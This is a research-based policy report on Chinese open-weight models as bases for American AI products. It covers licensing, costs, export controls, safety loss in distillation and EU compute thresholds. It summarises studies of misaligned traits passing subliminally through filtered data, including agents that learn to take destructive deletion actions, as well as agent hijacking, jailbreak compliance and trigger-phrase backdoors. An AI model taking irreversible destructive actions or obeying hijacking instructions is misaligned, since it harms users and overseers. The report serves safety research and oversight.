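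American developers offered few alternatives at the time. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's largest open-weight model used only 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, against Kimi's 32 billion, and that Google's largest had 27 billion weights in total. The American options had not improved much by November. In the ranking that the chairmen consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

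The public learned of Kimi's role in Cursor's Composer 2 because of a mistake. Within hours of the launch, a developer known as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging program and found an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again. Even some of Moonshot's staff may not have known about Kimi's role. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that they tested Composer 2 and publicly asked whether Cursor was complying with Kimi's licence, which requires large commercial products to display the model's name.

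Cursor used the same Kimi base for Composer 2.5 in May. This time its own training made up 85% of the total compute, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). Cursor's name changed to Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), which gives customers another name to trace if they want to know what its models were built on.

### How common Chinese bases are

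Developers around the world increasingly start from Chinese models, although none of the available figures show how many American products are built on them. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to spring 2026, more than any other country's (Hugging Face, 2026). At the end of 2022, the American share was over 60%, according to The Decoder.

Adaptations are better evidence of use than downloads, because someone had to do further work on the model. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 language models, found that Chinese models were the base for 10% of new adaptations in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Nearly all of the February share came from Alibaba's Qwen models. A new Qwen release that month may have raised the figure, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since the previous May.

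By August, Hugging Face had counted 151,448 adaptations of Qwen, with about 200 more appearing every day. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 adaptations and over 3 billion downloads in six months. Alibaba may be counting copies on other websites, or adaptations of adaptations.

Small models inflate all these totals. Those with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and a download for a student's experiment counts as much as one by a bank. Some large American models have also done well, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which were downloaded at roughly 17 to 20 times the benchmark that Lambert and Brand set for models of their size.

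Estimates of how much Chinese models are used depend heavily on the comparison. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, Chinese models handled 73% of the tokens that went through the ten most used open models in January 2026. But closed American models handle much of OpenRouter's traffic, and Chinese open models received nearly 30% of all its queries in some recent weeks, according to Memorandum. The newsletter also cites the investor Martin Casado, who estimated an 80% chance that an American startup using open-weight models is using Chinese ones. His estimate excludes startups that use only closed models.

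### Price

Many companies choose Chinese base models to save money. In March 2026, Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, according to *Cursor's new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5*. The standard version of Composer 2.5 launched at the same price as Composer 2.

The difference can decide whether a company that resells AI makes money. Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of what Harvey paid for models. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026).

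Prices are low partly because the weights are free. Any hosting company can offer the model, so the price covers computing and a modest profit but not necessarily the cost of training. The House chairmen add that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with the help of state investment funds and subsidised computing. If so, companies can't count on future models being as cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee also notes that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

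### The case for open weights

Even the chairmen want more open-weight models, as long as Americans make them. Open weights have the same advantages wherever a model comes from. One is that nobody can cut off users' access to a model they have downloaded.

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, including American ones (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company running a downloaded model would not have lost access to it.

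Local control also has everyday benefits. A hospital or a law firm can keep confidential files on its own machines. Airbnb's engineers can read the probabilities behind a model's answer and decide how certain the model must be before they block a text, which lets them balance wrongly blocked texts against missed violations.

Researchers also need weights to study a model's internal workings, change part of it to see what happens, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. A company can alter or retire a hosted model at any time. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models scientists choose. Among papers that used a single model family, Qwen accounted for 22% of the total and about half of the papers that used an open-weight model. Chinese models together accounted for about 60% of that open-weight group. A ban on Chinese weights would therefore interrupt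 a good deal of research, including safety research.

Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders examine it without the developer's permission. NIST, the American standards agency, could assess the hacking ability of Z.AI's newest model because anyone can download it. Outsiders who study a closed model depend on access that its owner can withdraw. But testers who have only the weights still can't see the training data, and they may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

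The argument about independence is weaker if everyone moves to the same few developers. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares the Chinese strategy to that of the American internet companies that gave away email and social networks and made money in other ways. A company that switches from OpenAI to Qwen can keep its present model indefinitely, which is an improvement, but it still relies on Alibaba to publish the next one.

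### Export controls after publication

Export controls require a seller to get a licence before sending something to a foreign buyer. That can work for a hosted model, because one company decides who gets access, as the Fable 5 episode showed. Once a developer has published the weights, there is no transaction to license, because anyone can download the file or copy it from someone else, and the developer does not know who has it.

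American export rules have generally not restricted published software and technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right stages. Once a model is public, a government can still restrict the chips developers need to train the next one, or try to persuade or compel them not to publish it.

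Those measures are harder to use against an import, because American export law governs what leaves the United States. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the Entity List, but this does not stop American companies from downloading its weights. China could stop its developers from publishing weights, and the chairmen report that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a limit would slow future imports, but American companies would keep the models they already have.

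A country that wants to restrict models already in circulation therefore has to regulate the people who use them, as the chairmen propose to do for federal contractors. Airbnb or DoorDash could comply because each knows which models it runs. But a contractor that bought Composer 2 on the day it launched would not have known the rule applied.

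## Which safety properties arrive with the capability

A company that downloads a model gets whatever the developer trained into the weights, including any refusals, but not the filters that ran on the developer's servers. A company that distils the model gets only what its own model learns from the original's answers. Much the same is true of anyone who trains on a published collection of model-written text, but someone else chose the questions and may not have said which model answered them. All of these importers can lose safeguards and also pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on.

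### Why refusals stay behind

A developer who distils a coding model, the teacher, sends it programming tasks and trains a student model on the solutions that work. The teacher would refuse few of these tasks, and the developer discards any refusals because they contain no code. The student can therefore learn to program well without being trained on how the teacher responds to a question about nerve agents.

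Whether the student refuses that question depends largely on the model it started from. A raw pre-trained model has not been trained to refuse, so the importer has to add that training. A model that already refuses harmful requests may do so less reliably after distillation, even if all the new data is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared students with the models they started from and found, across model families, that the students got better at their tasks but also complied more readily with harmful requests. The fixed text around each training prompt made this worse. The researchers trained adapters rather than all the weights and used other AI models to judge which answers were harmful, so the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary distillation.

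Distilling from a safe teacher does not necessarily make the student safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to help them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Only 3.1% of the jailbreaks worked on o1-mini, yet the students became less safe. One possible explanation is that they learned the teacher's rare failures and repeated them more often. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) gives this some support. Its students copied their teachers' mistakes disproportionately, and more so when their training relied more on the teacher. But fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so the teacher may not have been the cause.

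The results for DeepSeek's distilled models are mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions with undistilled models from Alibaba and Meta. On questions about discrimination and social values, one of Meta's undistilled models refused least, but the smallest distilled model gave the most harmful answers. Refusals can also be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the first sentence of reasoning in one model distilled from R1 could decide whether it refused a harmful request. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged more gradually.

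Developers can easily miss these changes. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distillation focus on whether the student kept the teacher's abilities, not on the student's safety.

A company that downloads R1 doesn't get DeepSeek's risk control system and has to build a filter of its own. DeepSeek's own tests give an idea of how much protection the company loses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and refused 5.6%. With the risk control system switched on, the unsafe share fell to around 10%, but refusals rose to around 25%.

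Adapting a downloaded model can also weaken the refusals trained into its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to build tamper-resistant safeguards and found that fine-tuning consistently undid them within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals by accident. A company that adapts a general model to summarise support calls should therefore retest the model's refusals afterwards if customers can ask it about anything else.

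### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait that its training data does not appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the original study's main experiment with open models.

The teacher is an ordinary chat model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages, in which the researchers write that the model loves cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune another copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They ask this student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each, and count how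 often "cat" appears in the answers.

The effect can be large. In Nief and colleagues' version with wolves, an unmodified Qwen model mentioned the animal in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the student mentioned them in up to 50.4%. When both training and testing used a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

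Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. The traits that passed to students included harmless ones, such as a fondness for wolves, but also misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developer intended. A developer who read the training data or searched it for forbidden words would find nothing wrong.

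### Why the starting model matters

The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out its core. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and someone gives the teacher a trait by changing its weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight does. The student now takes one training step to bring its own output closer to the teacher's. If the loss is the squared difference between the outputs, the step changes the student's weights by

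s = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether the student moved in the same direction as the teacher:

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's output has changed. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If Δ came from a small training step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will tend to increase its preference for owls too. If the student started from a different model, it would have a different matrix in place of Jᵀ, so the result would no longer be a square and could be negative.

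The theorem covers a single small step, while real distillation takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts over many steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on the ten digit outputs, then trained a student from the same initial weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student saw no digits during training, yet it recognised 55% of them on average over 100 runs, with results ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%.

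78% of the student's training steps pointed towards recognising digits, though only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still learned to match the meaningless outputs. This could work as a defence, but only for someone who already knows which trait to remove. A milder defence, which holds the student close to its original behaviour early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

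Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the cause inside language models. They found that an instruction to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. The vector makes the model favour cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it picks when it writes number lists. A student that learns to pick the same numbers ends up with a similar vector, and so with the preference. The side effects differ between models, which would explain why traits rarely pass from one model to another. A vector from the American model Olmo, for example, made Qwen's number lists harder rather than easier to predict.

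An auditor might find traces of this in the data. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that five tokens in each text carried about 70% of the measurable difference between biased and neutral teachers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the training signal from such data correlates with the teacher's steering vector. Both methods compare the data against a particular trait, so the auditor has to suspect that trait first.

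### How much an importer should worry

Subliminal learning is fragile in language models. Nief and colleagues found that the wolf preference was strongest with a medium-sized adapter and had nearly vanished with the largest. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with adapters. It usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. Nief and colleagues didn't see it at all in Meta's Llama 3.1.

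Even so, the effect extends beyond animals. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found that a dangerous habit passed between copies of Llama 3.1 acting as agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They first fine-tuned a teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or writing reports. The researchers threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "purge" or "wipe", and trained the student on the rest.

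The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as choosing whether to delete a suspicious file or do something reversible. The original Llama chose a destructive action first in 1.2% of trials, and the student did so in 35.5%. Part of the increase came from the style of the plans, which taught the student to act without investigating first. To isolate this effect, the researchers trained a control student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions instead of deletions.

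| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Attempts that permanently destroyed something, longer test |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

In the longer test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their commands took effect in a simulated system. The gap between the two students in that test is the best evidence that the habit itself had transferred. Dang and colleagues also had another AI model check the filtered plans for any hint of deletion. The model removed one of the 1,200 plans, and the habit still transferred.

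The filter may even have helped transmit the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans in different runs, so the student could have learned something from which tasks survived. But larger models lost few plans to the filter and still passed on the habit, so this can't be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues used adapters throughout, so their results don't show whether the effect would survive full fine-tuning.

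An importer mainly needs to know whether its student shares a starting model with the teacher. Claude and Kimi presumably don't, so hidden traits are unlikely to have passed between them this way, even if abilities did. But Qwen is now the base for most new adaptations, and a team that fine-tunes one version of Qwen on another's outputs may well have a student and teacher that share a starting model. Different starting models don't guarantee safety. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions in 25.5% of trials, against 16.2% for the original Qwen, although the student scored below the original in one of the three runs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a separate finding that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a wide enough range of subjects.

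### Government tests of Chinese models

The main official tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models did much worse on security. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

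CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during a user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

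Later Chinese models did better on some of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from July's tests. When CAISI used a program to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak.

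GLM-5.2 was much less cautious when a request did not sound malicious. In ten longer tasks, CAISI asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed a similar weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in a joint test in July 2026, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or break into a simulated company network. It completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, and the other attempts failed because it lacked the skill, not because it refused.

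Z.AI took more precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights on safety grounds, which an analyst at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed was a first for a Chinese laboratory. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Once the weights are public, anyone who runs them can leave out the screening and monitoring.

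These tests have several weaknesses as comparisons between countries. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's bare weights on its own servers, while the American models in the safeguard tests had their developers' filters switched on. CAISI acknowledges that testing Z.AI's own service might have given different results, and DeepSeek's figures for R1 suggest the difference could be large. Testing without Z.AI's filters is still the right approach for a company that intends to download the weights. The DeepSeek comparison included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but the published summary combines its results with those of the closed models.

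The samples are also small, and CAISI keeps some of its tests private, so outsiders can't repeat those tests. The biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. CAISI also has a political role. The White House's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". These are reasons to want outside replication, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

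CAISI tried to get around the models' refusals only by changing the prompts, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether, so a lasting repair has to change what the model knows.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models by filtering the training text for material that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a long list. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the pre-training text. A looser one had a small AI model review some of them and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% as much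 computing as the training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about biology that could be misused, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not give the models the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid a rival method that suppresses knowledge after training.

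Filtering a fact out of the training data does not stop a model from using it when someone supplies it, for example through a web search. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn from many kinds of text. The researchers used small models and trained them much less than the best models of that size are trained.

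An importer can't apply this method to a finished model, because the original developer has already chosen the pre-training text. Distillation offers another way. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem with "unlearning", or training a model to lose an ability. Most unlearning only hides the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

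They demonstrated this with a small model that had learned English and Korean. They trained it to imitate a model they had trained only on English, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so it had kept some of its Korean even though its outputs no longer showed it. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

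This suggested a practical method, which is to suppress the unwanted ability in a model and then distil that model into a new one with random weights. The student learns the abilities the teacher still shows, but not the suppressed one. Lee and colleagues found that this worked with three ways of suppressing Korean, and also for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. In some cases, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model that had never seen the removed material.

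Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They replaced each weight θ of the suppressed model with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a random number, β sets the strength of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to discard. The damaged model then learned from the undamaged one until it had recovered its useful abilities. A larger α made the removal last better but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. It was less impressive on a ready-made Google model with 2 billion weights. Dangerous knowledge was harder to restore, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%. Lee and colleagues blame the shortage of training data for the repair, which amounted to 0.015%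 of what Google had originally used.

An import can therefore be safer than the original model. A company that downloads a model gets its hidden knowledge along with its useful abilities, while distilling a suitably prepared teacher into a student with random weights can leave much of that knowledge behind. Starting from random weights should also make it harder for hidden traits to pass on, because the teacher and student no longer share their initial weights. But most importers can't afford to train their own model, so they start from someone else's trained model, which already has knowledge and habits that didn't come from the new teacher.

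### What a test at the point of import can establish

Without the developer's help, an importer can measure how often a model refuses, whether known attacks hijack it and how much virology knowledge it has. With the weights, the importer can also fine-tune a copy to see how quickly a missing ability returns. If it returns slowly, the underlying knowledge is probably absent rather than suppressed, though O'Brien and colleagues caution that a better attack than theirs might recover more. These results apply only to the version tested, so the importer has to repeat the tests if it adapts the model further.

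Tests are less reliable for behaviour that nobody thinks to look for. Dang and colleagues' student model scored about as well as the original Llama on general knowledge and mathematics, and it rarely destroyed anything when the task clearly forbade it. Its habit of deleting things appeared when the instructions were ambiguous and it had a deletion tool. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect, and this experiment shows how that could happen with a model from anywhere. An importer who knew what the teacher model had learned would have known to test for deletion.

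Some facts, such as whether the developer collected its data lawfully, depend entirely on the training history. Tests also can't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher model that was more destructive in response to a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit this behaviour. The researchers warn that the teacher may have learned it too weakly for this result to be reassuring.

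But even a complete history does not replace testing. Dang and colleagues ran the experiment with the deleting teacher three times, with the same method but different random choices. The three students chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8% of trials. The filter had left them 64, 127 and 245 plans to learn from, respectively. Their training records would have shown those counts, but not that the student with the fewest plans would be the most destructive.

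## How compute thresholds count borrowed capability

Regulators can't test every new model in depth, so some laws use training compute to decide which developers must assess their models for serious risks. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. A company that builds on someone else's model may do only a small part of the computing itself, so its duties can depend on how much of the other developer's compute it has to count.

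### Why legislators count operations

Compute became a legal measure because of scaling laws, the finding that models tend to perform better when developers use more compute to train them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission reads the AI Act, give a practical reason as well. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily:

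C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. One model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

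Developers know early how much compute a training run will use because they have to reserve chips before it starts. A developer that can foresee passing 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if the model is unfinished. This gives the Commission an earlier warning than any test of a finished model could.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP is a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2,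 2026. It calls compute an imperfect proxy for ability and says it may change its approach.

### How borrowing saves compute

A compute threshold works only if developers need a lot of compute to build a powerful model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that weaken the link between compute and capability.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
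|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning that exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Uses one model to train another | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Allow for the saving when applying the threshold |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20% to 76% less training compute | Allow for the saving when applying the threshold |
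| Extra computing in use | Lets the finished model work longer on each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer replaces about 100 times more training | Take this computing into account |

Model reuse includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new model learns by trial and error while imitating an existing one. In reincarnation, a developer reuses the results of earlier training instead of starting again. If these methods save the full factor of ten, a developer who would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level of ability would need only 5 × 10²⁴, half the European threshold.

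The factor of ten is a rough upper estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos drew it from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes, and they call for better measurements. The real saving must also vary widely by task, since distillation has transferred mathematical reasoning much more readily than factual knowledge.

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, the two main thresholds in force were the European one and the one in Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither text made clear whether a student's developer had to count the compute behind a teacher that was itself below the threshold. The European Commission answered that question in July 2025, in favour of the student's developer.

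### What the Commission counts

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. An annex to the guidelines applies the rule to particular cases.

| Compute used for | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's own weights | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data for its training, including discarded answers | Yes |
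| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training existing weights that the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that grades answers | No |
| Safety tests and other diagnostic work | No |
| Research that only teaches people how to train better | No |

A developer that has a teacher model write 100 answers and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. If the teacher runs on a rival's servers, the developer presumably has to count that compute too, since the exception depends on whether the data is public, not on who owns the computers. That compute is hard to estimate because companies with closed models rarely disclose how many weights they use for each token. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% and asks developers to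 document their assumptions.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text, as with unlabelled model-written web pages. However, this means the compute used to generate a model's answers stops counting once someone publishes them. The Commission gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training compute.

A company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and starts its own training from those weights must count all of that compute, whereas a company that distils the same model into a new one counts none of it. An importer near the threshold therefore has a legal reason to choose distillation, even though a distilled model is less likely to keep the original model's refusals.

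Some lawyers have described the rule differently. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), developers of distilled models must also count the compute behind the original model. The annex directly contradicts this. The confusion may come from another part of the guidelines, where the Commission interprets "model" broadly. If a company develops a model further after the main training run, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate.

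A laboratory that distils its own large model may have the same duties for the small version, whatever the compute count. The Commission applies this approach only to work by the original provider or on its behalf. An outside company that distils the same model benefits from the exclusion and isn't subject to the broad definition, so the stricter treatment falls on the laboratory that already had to follow the safety rules.

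The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind the courts. It does not appear to have revised them. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives July 18, 2025 as the publication date, and as of May 2026 it listed no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026 in one place and April 28, 2026 in another, but the contents it describes match the 2025 text. It also covers the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, and mentions no change to how developers count compute.

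### A student below the threshold

A hypothetical example shows how much the exclusion matters. A laboratory spends 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP training a teacher model, 20 times the European threshold. Another company then trains a student model with 70 billion randomly initialized weights on 10 trillion tokens. The teacher generated 500 billion of those tokens privately for the company, using 400 billion weights for each token.

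Training the student takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

When the teacher writes text, it only makes predictions and does not adjust its weights, so the number of operations per weight is about two instead of six. The private data therefore adds

2 × (400 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁹) = 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The total is 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold and 2.3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If the Commission also counted the teacher's training, the total would be about 2.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than for the teacher alone.

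The rule on private data makes little difference here. If the company kept only one in ten of the teacher's tokens, it would have to count 5 trillion tokens instead of 500 billion, and the total would still be 8.2 × 10²⁴. It would need about 7.3 trillion tokens from the teacher to reach the 10²⁵ threshold. Lambert's highest estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax together took from Claude is 400 billion tokens. That would add about 3% of the threshold if Claude used as many weights per token as the teacher in this example.

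The student may be less capable than its teacher, because it is much smaller and only 5% of its training text came from the teacher. But the regulator could not tell from the compute count whether the student was an ordinary 70-billion-weight model or one that had acquired some of the teacher's most dangerous abilities.

### The one-third rule

Companies that start from downloaded weights need a different rule, because thousands of them make small changes to the same models. The AI Act places most duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modifier used more than a third as much training compute as the original developer.

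The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would penalise people who modify large models. For example, training on a billion extra tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with 70 billion weights as for one with 7 billion.

A modifier above the limit usually has to document only its own changes and new training data. The duties are much heavier if the original model posed a systemic risk, because the law then presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess the risks itself. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

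If a company downloads an open model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it uses a sixth of the original compute. The limit is a third, or 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company does not become a provider.

If the company neither knows the original model's training compute nor can estimate it, the Commission uses the legal threshold instead. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same fine-tuning now makes the company a provider. For other general-purpose models, the limit falls to a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

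| What the modifier knows about the original model | Limit | Does 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ | No |
| It poses a systemic risk, but its compute is unknown and impossible to estimate | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

A company can thus acquire serious duties because another developer did not disclose how much compute it used. This should be rare with open models, because anyone can see the number of weights and many developers say how many tokens they used. If the example model has 100 billion weights and learned from 50 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3 × 10²⁵. Even if the true figure were 30% lower, a third of it would be 7 × 10²⁴, still more than the company used.

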